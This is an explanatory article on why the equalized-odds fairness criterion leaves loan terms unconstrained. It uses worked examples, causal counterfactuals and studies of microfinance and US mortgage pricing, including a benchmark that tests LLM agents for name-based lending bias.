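# Equalized odds and unequal loan terms: treatment disparity among approved borrowers

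## Approval, loan terms and equalized odds

A lender decides whether to approve a loan application and, if it does, sets the terms: the amount, interest rate, duration, instalments and any conditions. Statistical models that learn from past loans now inform both decisions, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed numerical tests for whether such a model serves different groups of people equally well. Equalized odds, one of the most widely used of these tests, compares the errors a model makes about each group when it sorts applicants into those to approve and those to reject. A bank can pass the test and still lend approved women less than approved men, or charge them more. Such a difference between groups in the terms of approved loans is a treatment disparity, and people disagree about when one is unfair and how to measure it.

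*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses four letters to label the information in a lender's records. A fifth symbol, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the standard notation for a model's prediction.

| Symbol | Meaning | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| S | Group | Gender, age or race |
| X | Covariates, the facts about the applicant | Salary, savings, employment history |
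| Z | Loan terms | Amount, duration, interest rate |
| Y | Outcome | 1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not |
| Ŷ | Predicted decision | 1 for approval, 0 for rejection |

Much earlier work had no separate Z. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024), in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, point out that researchers usually group applicant characteristics and loan terms together as "features", so a 48-month duration is treated as the same kind of variable as the applicant's salary. Separating the two shows which variables the lender controls. In practice that control is partial, since applicants usually ask for a particular sum and the amount on the contract reflects both the request and the lender's answer. A lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them, so for rejected applicants Y stands for whether they would have repaid.

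### What equalized odds requires

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as a condition of independence. Among applicants with the same outcome Y, the prediction Ŷ must not depend on the group S. For two groups and a yes/no decision this comes to

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0,

where P is a probability and the bar means "among applicants with". Taking y = 1 gives the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. Taking y = 0 gives the false positive rate, the share of people who would default that it approves. Both must match across groups.

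Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 80 people in group 0 would repay but only 50 in group 1.

| | Group 0, would repay | Group 0, would default | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Rejected | 16 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| Share approved | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

This lender satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. It still approves 68 people from group 0 and 50 from group 1, because the criterion allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do.

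Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but those who would default need not. If the lender in the table approved 20 of group 1's would-be defaulters instead of 10, it would violate equalized odds but still satisfy equal opportunity.

### What the criterion was for

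Hardt and colleagues found two existing, simpler approaches inadequate. The first, hiding applicants' group from the model, fails because other features, which they call redundant encodings, often reveal it. The second, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. A lender can meet that requirement while choosing carefully among the applicants of one group and carelessly among those of the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates, since approving exactly the people who would repay would mean approving a larger share of one group. Equalized odds always permits the perfect model, and it becomes easier to satisfy as a lender's predictions improve.

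They argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. A lender typically approves everyone above a cut-off score, and the score may separate good risks from bad ones well in a large group but poorly in a small one. A lender interested only in profit has little reason to fix this, because studying a small group may cost more than it earns. The lender therefore turns away many people in that group who would have repaid, and they are the ones harmed by the poor prediction. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be repayers in both groups. Where it cannot tell them from would-be defaulters, it has to lower the cut-off and lend to some of each. The losses then fall on the lender, which, unlike the rejected applicants, can reduce them by investing in better prediction.

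Equalized odds is stricter because it also forbids the lender from screening out defaulters more effectively in a group whose defaults it predicts well. The lender's performance in every group therefore falls to the level it can reach in the group it predicts worst, however small that group is. Meeting the criterion usually requires different cut-offs for different groups, and often a random draw for applicants whose scores lie between two cut-offs.

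The incentive works only where better prediction is possible. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine that most defaults follow unexpected job losses and that one group holds more precarious jobs. If nobody can foresee the layoffs, more data will not equalize the error rates. They also note that a decision maker who bears the cost of a fairness measure may pass it on to the people it makes decisions about. This matters in lending because the lender that must approve more doubtful applicants also sets the interest rate. The claim that the lender pays is therefore strongest if the lender decides only whether to approve a loan.

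Hardt and colleagues described equalized odds as a way to find possible problems that someone with knowledge of the field should then investigate. They held that neither compliance nor violation is enough to establish whether a model is fair.

### Two meanings of "equally qualified"

In equalized odds, a qualified applicant is one who would repay (qualification by outcome). People who complain about loans usually mean that two applicants with the same income, debts and credit history are equally qualified and should have received the same offer (qualification by covariates).

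*Relative notions of fairness* connects the two meanings to different views of equal opportunity. On the narrow view, decision makers should treat people alike if they are currently similar in the ways that matter for the task. On the middle view, they should discount some present differences, because past injustice produced them, and bear part of the cost. The chapter links equal error rates loosely to both views and concedes that they are harder to justify by a moral principle than the other common criteria. Conditional demographic parity is based directly on covariates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates it with credit scores: men and women with the same score must have the same chance of approval, even if their average scores, and therefore their overall approval rates, differ.

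The two meanings can conflict even when a lender is entirely consistent. Suppose applicants have either strong or weak financial records, and in both groups 90% of those with strong records and 50% of those with weak ones would repay. The lender approves everyone with a strong record and rejects everyone with a weak one. Group 0 has 80 applicants with strong records and 20 with weak ones, while group 1 has 40 with strong records and 60 with weak ones. In group 0, 82 people would repay and the lender approves 72 of them, or 88%. In group 1, 66 would repay and it approves 36, or 55%. The lender has treated equal records equally but badly failed equal opportunity. To pass without turning away anyone with a strong record, it would have to approve most applicants with weak records in group 1 while rejecting applicants with identical records in group 0, who could reasonably object.

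Both meanings of qualification are defensible. Defining it by outcome avoids taking the lender's chosen covariates for granted, which matters because a record can understate how reliable someone is. But nobody knows the outcome when the borrower signs. An approved borrower who suspects unfair terms can only compare her record with someone else's, so most disputes over loan terms rely on covariates and become disputes about which ones a lender may legitimately count.

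### Three meanings of "treatment"

For Majumdar and colleagues, treatment means the loan terms, Z, much as a medical treatment is what a doctor gives a patient. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use nearly the same phrase for a different thing. Their "treatment disparity" is a model's formal use of group membership in reaching a decision, and a model that never receives S as an input has "treatment parity". They chose these words to keep the technical property apart from the legal term "disparate treatment", which covers decisions based on a protected trait and intentional discrimination through a stand-in for one. (Its companion, "disparate impact", concerns neutral practices that burden a protected group without adequate justification.)

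A bank can have any one of these without the others. If its model never sees gender and sets loan amounts by income, and the women who apply earn less, approved women will receive smaller loans. The bank then has a disparity in loan terms but still satisfies treatment parity in Lipton's sense. A second bank might use separate cut-offs for men and women to satisfy equalized odds, then give every approved borrower an identical loan. It has no disparity in terms, but its model uses group membership.

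Lipton and colleagues show that a formally blind rule can still use group membership. If the covariates reveal the group exactly, so that S = g(X) for some known function g, then any rule f(X, S) that uses the group can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)). The rewritten rule takes only X as input and makes the same decision as the original for every applicant. It counts as blind, but they argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the original.

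### Causal graphs, counterfactuals and mediators

Error rates cannot show why two groups differ, and Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own criterion. They constructed two imaginary worlds. In one, an applicant's financial activity reflects whether he or she will repay and has no other connection to the group. Because the groups repay at different rates, the most accurate score adds an adjustment for group membership. In the other, the groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. Only the first score looks like profiling, yet they chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both scores, and telling the worlds apart requires assumptions about what causes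 what.

A causal graph represents such assumptions with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For lending, Majumdar and colleagues draw arrows from S and X to Z, because the lender may use both the group and the record when it sets terms. An arrow from S to X allows for group's effects on income or savings before anyone applies for a loan. Another runs from Z to Y, since the size and length of a loan can affect whether the borrower repays it. Each arrow marks a possible effect, which may be zero.

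Intervening on a quantity means setting its value and letting the rest of the system respond, rather than just observing it. If borrowers with long loans default more often, this may be because lenders give long loans to people with weaker finances; giving everyone a 48-month loan would show the effect of duration itself. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) similarly separates the total variation, which is the difference between groups in the data, from the total effect, which is the difference that would follow from an intervention on group membership. The total variation can include an association that group membership did not cause. If one ethnic group happens to live mostly in a region where banks lend cautiously, some of the gap in loan amounts may come from the region.

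A counterfactual describes the terms that one applicant would have received had her group been different. Suppose, for illustration, that income in thousands of dollars is X = 40 + 8S + u and that the bank lends Z = 0.5X + 2S + v. Here S is 0 for women and 1 for men, u covers everything else that affects the person's income, and v covers everything else that affects the loan. A woman earns 45 and borrows 21.5. The calculation has three steps.

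1. Work out her individual circumstances from what the bank observed. Her income implies u = 5, and her loan then implies v = −1.
2. Change S from 0 to 1, leaving u and v as they are.
3. Run the equations again. Her income becomes 53 and her loan 27.5.

Her loan would have been $6,000 larger. The change affects Z directly, through the bank's use of gender, and indirectly, from S to X and then to Z. Income is a mediator here, a quantity that carries part of a cause's effect. Changing only the S in the bank's equation, with her income held at 45, isolates the direct path and gives a loan of 23.5, or $2,000 more. Raising her income to 53 while leaving that S at 0 isolates the path through income and gives 25.5, or $4,000 more. The two parts add up to the whole because these equations are simple sums. They might not if the bank gave extra income more weight for men than for women.

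Majumdar and colleagues use this division to define total treatment disparity, which counts both paths, and direct treatment disparity, which counts only the first. No bank's records contain the same applicant as both a woman and a man, so every such figure depends on the equations used to calculate it and on the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects several of the quantities at once.

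## Why equalized odds leaves loan terms open

A lender can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still have a treatment disparity of any size. Hardt and colleagues describe their criterion as oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of the group S, the outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ. An auditor can therefore check it using those three columns of the lender's records, without looking at the loan terms, Z.

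The joint distribution of all four quantities splits into two factors:

P(S, Y, Ŷ, Z) = P(S, Y, Ŷ) × P(Z | S, Y, Ŷ).

Equalized odds restricts the first factor but not the second, which describes the terms the lender gives to people in each group. A lender that satisfies equalized odds would still satisfy it under any other rule for setting terms. The same holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and any other test that uses only S, Y and Ŷ.

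### A loan book that passes the test

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, approved | 720 | 720 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average loan | $20,000 | $17,000 |
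| Average interest rate | 10% | 12% |

The lender satisfies equalized odds. It also satisfies demographic parity, since it approves 76% of each group. In both groups, 5.3% of approved borrowers default. Yet the lender lends $15.2 million to group A and $12.9 million to group B. A group B borrower with the group's average loan and rate owes $2,040 for a year's interest on the full balance, while the equivalent group A borrower owes $2,000 on a loan that is $3,000 larger.

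The first six rows of the table would stay the same if the lender gave group B the same terms as group A, or if it cut group B's loans to $5,000. The figures also don't show whether the existing gap is unfair. Group B may have asked for smaller loans or have lower incomes, and equalized odds doesn't account for either possibility.

This reasoning assumes that each person's outcome is fixed, but loan terms can affect repayment. Suppose harsher terms cause 72 of the 720 approved borrowers in group B who would have repaid to default, and nothing else changes. Group B now has 728 people who would repay, of whom the lender approved 648, so the true positive rate falls only slightly, from 90% to 89%. The false positive rate rises from 20% to 41%, because 112 of the 272 defaulters now have loans. An auditor would see a violation of equalized odds that makes the lender appear too lenient in approving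 group B, when the lender had actually charged them too much.

A lender could extend equalized odds to loan terms by treating the terms Z as part of the decision and requiring Ŷ and Z together to be independent of S given Y. This would be a much stricter rule, because people who repay would need to have the same distribution of loan sizes in both groups, even if one group had asked for smaller loans.

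### Past terms listed as facts about the applicant

Researchers often group loan terms with the applicant's own features, which makes it easy to miss that equalized odds does not constrain those terms. For example, the German Credit dataset, which researchers have used for years to test fairness methods, records the amount and duration of each loan alongside the borrower's personal details. A model trained on it normally takes all of them as inputs.

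Suppose a loan officer gave a man $20,000 and a woman with the same salary and savings $17,000. The dataset records loan size as a feature, so the two appear as different kinds of applicants. An auditor who compares applicants with the same features will match the woman with a man who also borrowed $17,000. The auditor can then check whether the model scores those two differently, but not whether the officer lent women less, because the matching has removed the difference in loan size.

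The recorded outcomes have a related problem because each borrower repaid or defaulted under terms the lender chose. Kanubala and colleagues warn of a loop in which a lender sets terms that make repayment harder for a group it considers risky, and the resulting defaults then appear to confirm its opinion. They therefore treat amount and duration in German Credit as the lender's decisions, as Majumdar and colleagues later did in an experiment on four lending datasets.

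Loan size and leverage (borrowing relative to the value of a property) can also affect who gets approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) examines home loans in which 93.1% of women and 93.2% of men had favourable outcomes, yet the two groups differed in loan size, leverage and interest rate. Rejected applicants from a group that borrows more against each property typically need a larger cut in borrowing, or a larger rise in income, to reach the approval threshold, even when error rates are equal. Average interest rates differed only slightly, at 4.91% in one group and 4.94% in the other, or about $90 a year on a $300,000 balance.

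### Different cut-offs change the mix of borrowers

Meeting equalized odds can create a gap in average loan terms. When a lender lowers the cut-off for one group to meet the criterion, it approves riskier borrowers from that group, and if it charges more for risk, the group's average interest rate goes up.

In another example, a lender sorts applicants from groups C and D into three score bands that predict repayment equally well in both groups.

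| Score band | Share who would repay | Applicants in C | Applicants in D | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 800 | 400 | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 100 | 300 | 14% |
| Low | 50% | 200 | 300 | No loans offered |

At first the lender approves only the high band. Every borrower pays 10%, so there is no gap in price, but the lender fails equalized odds. Among people who would repay, it approves 80% in C and 48% in D. Among people who would default, it approves 40% in C and 16% in D.

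The lender then lowers the cut-off for D so that the middle band qualifies. It approves 600 of the 750 people in D who would repay (80%) and 100 of the 250 who would default (40%). These rates are the same as in C, so the lender satisfies equalized odds. But D's borrowers now pay 11.7% on average, while C's still pay 10%.

Nobody in D is worse off. The 400 original borrowers pay what they paid before, and another 300 people have loans that the lender would previously have refused. The average gap widened as access to credit improved, so an auditor who looked only at average rates would draw the wrong conclusion. But the objection about equal records still applies to the 100 middle-band applicants in C.

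How much this matters in practice depends on how risky the borrowers near the cut-off are. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), an economic study of US consumer credit, estimates that barely approved borrowers default 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. Among barely approved borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of others, so the lending standard seems to have been about the same for both. Lowering it for one group would therefore bring in people of above-average risk. The effect on price would depend on how much more the lender charges for higher risk, and some lenders charge everyone the same rate.

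### A synthetic example with a $25,384 gap

*Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) builds an artificial dataset to show that equal error rates can coexist with unequal funding. The dataset has 48,842 applicants, about a third of them women. Salaries average $50,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000. Each applicant has a "base" loan amount, which averages $500,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000. Men request the base amount and women request $50,000 more.

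The correct decision in this dataset is to grant the loan if the base amount is no more than ten times the applicant's salary. About half of each group qualifies. The label Y records whether an applicant meets this rule, whereas in the lending examples above it concerned repayment. The researchers added age, education and other details at random, only to make the rule harder to learn, and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It classified about 83% of applicants correctly.

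They then adjusted the model's decisions to satisfy different fairness criteria and measured how much money each group received, counting rejected applicants as receiving nothing and approved applicants as receiving the full amount they requested. When the decisions satisfied equalized odds exactly, accuracy was about 79.5% and women received $25,384 more per applicant than men, a larger gap than before the adjustment. Demographic parity also widened the gap, while the researchers' own optimisation method, which targets the funding gap directly, could remove it.

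Nearly all of the $25,384 follows from the difference in requests. If the adjusted model approves about half of each group, as the rule does, an extra $50,000 per request adds about $25,000 per applicant. That leaves less than $400 for everything else. Counting rejections as zero also makes the figure smaller than the gap between approved borrowers, which would be about $50,000.

The example shows that equalized odds does not guarantee equal funding, since one counterexample is enough, but it is weak evidence about how lenders behave. The simulated lender only accepts or refuses requests and never sets an amount. Its rule for granting loans treats applicants unequally by ignoring the extra $50,000 that women request. A woman with a salary of $50,000 who asks for $540,000 qualifies because her base amount is $490,000, but a man with the same salary and request does not. Without that concession,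 the lender would have rejected most of the women's larger requests.

### Smaller loans for women in Rio de Janeiro

Real lenders do set loan amounts. Agier and Szafarz (2013), in *Microfinance and Gender*, studied 34,000 applications to a Brazilian microfinance institution and found no gender bias in who was refused, but they did find bias in loan size. The gap between men's and women's loans grew disproportionately with the scale of the borrower's project, which they call a glass ceiling. The pattern was the same whether the loan officer was a man or a woman.

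An earlier paper on the same lender, *Credit to Women Entrepreneurs* (Agier and Szafarz, 2011), uses data from 1997 to 2007 and identifies the lender as VivaCred, which lends to very small businesses in low-income neighbourhoods. VivaCred charged every client the same 3.9% a month, so loan size was the only term it tailored to the borrower and the only one in which unequal treatment could appear.

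| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Average request (Brazilian reais) | 1,518 | 1,237 |
| Average loan (Brazilian reais) | 1,136 | 891 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Loss as a share of the loan | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Women received 245 reais less than men on average, but they had also asked for 281 less. The researchers therefore compared applicants with the same request, business profits, credit history and other recorded characteristics, and corrected for the fact that only approved applicants have a loan size. They found that a first-time female borrower received about 26 reais less than a similar man, roughly a tenth of the raw gap. This difference is small next to an average loan of around 1,000 reais, but far too large relative to its margin of error to be chance. The gap may also have grown with borrowing experience. Each previous loan added about 39 reais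 to a man's next loan and about 36 to a woman's, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

Agier and Szafarz call the result discrimination because women were also the better risk. With the same controls, the lender lost 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points less on loans to women. A lender that responded only to risk would have had no reason to lend them less. Agier and Szafarz acknowledge that loan officers may have learned something relevant but unrecorded in face-to-face interviews. They also ask whether women request smaller loans because they expect unfair treatment. If so, controlling for the amount requested hides part of the disparity, and 26 reais is an underestimate.

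Whether VivaCred satisfied equalized odds depends on whether its rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows. The true positive rate would be lowest if all of them would have repaid, and even then it would be 94.2% for men and 94.5% for women. The two rates therefore differ by at most about six points, which is close to equal opportunity. The false positive rate is much less certain. So few borrowers defaulted that it could be anywhere from about a third to 100% in either group, depending on how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. VivaCred is a real case of near-equal approval with unequal terms, but whether it fully met equalized odds cannot be established from its records.

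### Measuring equalized odds in US mortgages

Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, found a partial way around the missing outcomes. When one lender refuses an applicant and another approves them, the applicant's repayment record on the approved loan also supplies an outcome for the refused application.

The researchers started with about 207 million applications, after filtering, that US lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and linked approved loans to later payment records. The application data contain no personal identifiers, so they used a clustering algorithm to find near-identical applications likely to come from one person. They estimate that 92% of the clusters are single individuals. A borrower counts as defaulting if they fall more than 90 days behind within two years.

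Among people who took out a loan and did not default, about half of White applicants and more than two-thirds of Black applicants had been refused at least once, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Among those who did default, about two-thirds of both groups had been refused at least once. By this measure, the market fails equal opportunity, and therefore equalized odds, entirely because of how it treats Black applicants who repay.

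These are not quite the error rates in Hardt and colleagues' definition. The sample leaves out anyone who applied only once or was refused by every lender. The measure also counts people with at least one refusal, so a group whose members each send more applications will tend to look worse even if every lender treats its applications the same as other groups'.

Elzayn and colleagues state in their introduction that they do not study loan pricing. Their method also assumes that an applicant's chance of default does not depend on which lender makes the loan. This lets them apply the outcome of the accepted loan to the refused application, but it rules out the possibility that one lender's higher interest rate causes a default that another lender's rate would have avoided. If lenders eliminated the 17.4-point gap, the study's measure of equalized odds would improve whether or not Black borrowers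 paid more for their loans.

The data do include some loan terms. The median loan was $177,000 for Black borrowers and $190,000 for White borrowers, but these medians reflect house prices, incomes and the amounts requested as well as anything lenders did.

### Recording the price along with the decision

An audit can avoid this omission by collecting loan terms from the start. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did so in *AgentFairBench*, which tests AI agents built on large language models. In the lending task, an agent reads an invented loan application and returns both an approval decision and an interest-rate tier from 1 (the best) to 5. The researchers submitted each application in six versions that differed only in the applicant's name, chosen to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

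Two models completed the lending task: Haiku, a commercial model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Each judged 12 applications under five sets of instructions, some of which asked it to reason first or to imagine a debate between reviewers. For Haiku, the best and worst tiers given to the six versions of an application differed by 0.67 to 0.83 of a tier on average. Haiku's answers also vary when it receives the same application twice, and this random variation alone would produce larger differences than those observed. The differences are therefore not evidence of a penalty based on the applicant's name.

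Morla and colleagues had made the opposite mistake in an earlier draft. They divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and took the result of about 2.4 as a sign of disparity. But if random numbers follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of six are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two are. This effect accounted for almost all of the apparent disparity. The same error could affect any audit that compares loan terms across several groups.

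Changing the applicant's name from a White man's reversed the approval decision in at most two of the 12 applications for Haiku and at most one for Llama. After correction for the number of tests, neither model showed a consistent difference between groups in its interest-rate tiers. Llama's tiers varied more than chance would predict under one set of instructions, which let it ask for further information, but no group consistently received better or worse tiers, and the researchers treat the result as scatter.

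Twelve applications is a small sample, however. In a parallel hiring task, four statistically significant group differences appeared only after the researchers increased the number of profiles from 12 to 24, and they did not expand the lending task in the same way. The tier comparison also includes applications that the agent rejected, so it does not isolate the terms of approved loans. The applicants are invented, so none repays or defaults. The benchmark can therefore compare approvals and prices across groups, but it has no outcome Y for calculating equalized odds.

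## The view that borrowers' covariates account for the gap

Two groups can receive different average loan terms from a lender that takes no account of group membership. Lenders charge more where they expect larger losses, and groups often differ in credit score, income, savings and the kind of loan they take out. People who hold this view conclude that a raw gap proves little. They want to know whether borrowers with the same financial record received the same terms, a condition called conditional parity. For loan terms Z, group S and covariates X, it requires

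E[Z | S = 0, X = x] = E[Z | S = 1, X = x] for every x,

where E stands for an average and x for one particular financial record.

Applicants' records do differ between groups. Popick found in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* (2022) that the median credit score among US applicants for conventional home-purchase loans (those without government insurance) in 2020 was 766 for White applicants, 746 for Hispanic applicants and 734 for Black applicants. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev show in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) that Black applicants also tried to borrow a larger share of the property's value than White applicants with the same credit score. They suggest that differences in family wealth may explain this, since people with less wealth have less money for a down payment.

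### How expected losses enter the interest rate

Adjusting the interest rate to each borrower's expected loss is called risk-based pricing. Take a lender that makes one-year loans. Let f be the rate it pays for the money it lends, m its running costs and profit margin, p the borrower's chance of default, and L the share of the loan that it loses in a default. The lender's expected receipts have to cover the loan, the funding and the margin:

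(1 − p)(1 + r) + p(1 − L) = 1 + f + m, which gives r = (f + m + pL) / (1 − p).

| | Low-risk borrower | High-risk borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of funds (f) | 4% | 4% |
| Running costs and margin (m) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of default (p) | 2% | 6% |
| Share lost in a default (L) | 60% | 60% |
| Expected loss (pL) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Interest rate (r) | 7.3% | 10.2% |

The rate is slightly higher than the sum of its parts because only the borrowers who repay pay any interest.

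Suppose a lender sets everyone's rate with the same formula, and 80% of the borrowers in group A are low-risk but only 50% of those in group B are. Group A then pays 7.9% on average and group B 8.8%, a gap of 86 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the lender also added 50 basis points to every rate in group B, the raw gap would grow to 136, and comparing borrowers with the same risk would isolate the 50 basis points it added.

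The formula depends on the lender's estimate of p, which may be less accurate for one group than for another. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025), for example, reports that a US online lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women.

The formula also assumes that the lender bears the loss, but for most US mortgages someone else does. According to official figures cited by Popick, 63% of new mortgages in 2020 were conventional loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guarantee loans against default. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insured another 10%. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjust their prices according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the property's value), so those covariates still affect what a borrower pays. But if two borrowers in the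 same cell of the grid pay different rates, the lender's exposure to default is a poor explanation.

### What the main covariates absorb

Since 2018, many US lenders have had to report each applicant's credit score, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at a federal bank regulator, used these reports to measure how much of the interest rate gap the three covariates could explain. Their main sample contains 3.8 million conventional 30-year home-purchase loans from 2018 and 2019. The table gives each group's average interest rate relative to White borrowers', in basis points.

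| Borrowers compared | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +17.8 | +21.2 | −12.9 |
| Adjusted for the three covariates on a straight-line scale | +4.3 | +11.0 | −11.9 |
| In the same combination of narrow bands for all three | +0.4 | +9.6 | −10.3 |
| In the same bands and with the same lender | +1.0 | +2.0 | −8.3 |

The three covariates account for almost the whole gap for Black borrowers. For Hispanic borrowers they account for a little over half, and most of the rest disappears when customers of the same lender are compared. Hispanic borrowers seem to have used lenders that charged everyone more. Every lender in a market could therefore satisfy conditional parity while the market as a whole did not, and a regulator examining one lender at a time would find nothing wrong. The lower rates for Asian borrowers mostly remain, and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev suggest that these borrowers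 may more often pay an upfront fee to reduce their rate.

The data leave out some things lenders consider, such as cash reserves. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev therefore calculated how strong an omitted factor must be to explain the gaps that remained before they compared customers of the same lender. A factor as strong as credit score in predicting both interest rates and group membership could not eliminate the Hispanic gap, but one twice as strong could. The remaining Black gap was so small that a much weaker factor could eliminate it.

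These figures cover only people who got a loan. Among applicants for the same type of mortgage, lenders refused Black applicants 8.4 percentage points more often than White applicants. The difference was still 2.7 points among applicants who also had the same lender and fell in the same covariate bands. The three covariates thus explain less of the gap in refusals than of the gap in price. If refusals removed the Black applicants who would have faced the highest rates, the rate gap among approved borrowers understates the gap among all applicants.

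Borrowers also sort themselves by loan product. Median credit scores for FHA home-purchase applicants in 2020 were 664 for Black applicants, 676 for Hispanic applicants and 673 for White applicants, much closer together than the medians for conventional applicants. Researchers usually analyse the two products separately because a study that pooled them would partly measure who uses which.

### Interest rates and discount points

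A mortgage has an upfront price as well as an interest rate, and borrowers can trade one for the other. A discount point is a fee of 1% of the loan, paid at the start in return for a lower rate. With negative points, known as lender credits, the lender contributes to the upfront costs and charges a higher rate. The combinations offered to a borrower make up a menu.

Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, reproduce one such menu from a price-comparison website in December 2020, for a $300,000 loan.

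| Points | Upfront cost | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 2.5% |
| 0.67 | $2,010 | 2.375% |
| 1.404 | $4,212 | 2.25% |

Paying the $2,010 fee saves about $375 a year in interest at first, so it takes more than five years to recover. Someone who expects to move in three years is better off with the 2.5% rate, and someone who can't afford the fee has to take that rate. If one group has less cash available, it will pay higher interest rates on average even though every borrower was offered the same options.

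This possibility became central to a dispute about race and mortgage pricing. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared borrowers of equivalent risk and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher rates, both on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and on FHA loans. The differences were especially large in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents. The researchers estimate that these differences cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fintech lenders (technology companies that lend mainly online) had gaps similar to those of other lenders. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015, and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

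In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) objected that an earlier version of this research did not directly observe discount points. They argued that without data on points, nobody could tell whether a borrower with a higher rate had received a worse offer or had chosen to pay less upfront.

### Bhutta and Hizmo's test with FHA loans

Bhutta and Hizmo, economists at the US Federal Reserve, chose FHA loans because the insurance leaves lenders with little or no default risk, so they have little reason to use race as a proxy for that risk. The insurance premiums do not vary with credit score. Leaving aside loans reserved for military veterans, nearly 55% of Black and Hispanic home buyers used FHA loans in 2014 and 2015.

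The data came from three sources. FHA records gave the interest rate and the borrower's finances, and reports under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act added race, ethnicity and the lender's identity. Discount points came from Optimal Blue, a platform that lenders use to lock a borrower's rate. The first two sources yielded about 971,000 loans, of which about 158,000 were matched to Optimal Blue. In the larger sample, the gaps in interest rates relative to White borrowers shrank as the comparison became closer.

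| Adjusted for | Black (basis points) | Hispanic (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.6 | +10.5 |
| County and week | +7.9 | +6.5 |
| Also credit score, income, gender and any co-borrower | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| Also the lender | +3.1 | +1.6 |

The gaps in the last row are small but statistically significant. In the sample with discount points, Black borrowers again paid 3.1 basis points more in interest than similar White customers of the same lender, but they paid 0.083 fewer discount points. Hispanic borrowers paid 2.3 basis points more and 0.05 fewer discount points. On a $200,000 loan, the average Black borrower paid about $166 less at the start and about $62 more in interest each year, so the loan cost her more overall if she kept it for more than about three years.

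Whether the lender treated a Black or Hispanic borrower differently depends on what a White borrower would have received for accepting the same rate. Bhutta and Hizmo divided the loans into ten bands by interest rate and calculated the average points that Black, Hispanic and White borrowers paid in each band. The averages were virtually identical across the three groups. Even at rates 40 to 60 basis points above the market benchmark, the groups received the same credits on average. Bhutta and Hizmo conclude that lenders offered everyone the same trade-off between rate and upfront cost, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers more often chose a higher rate and a lower upfront cost.

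Bhutta and Hizmo repeated the comparison for each of the 100 largest lenders. At a given interest rate, Black borrowers paid more in points at half of these lenders and less at the other half. At 85 of the lenders, the difference was less than $250 on a $175,000 loan. At three, Black borrowers paid between $500 and $900 more, but a few lenders had large differences in Black borrowers' favor, so Bhutta and Hizmo were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from either group. They also found no significant racial or ethnic difference in other fees after adjusting for borrowers' characteristics.

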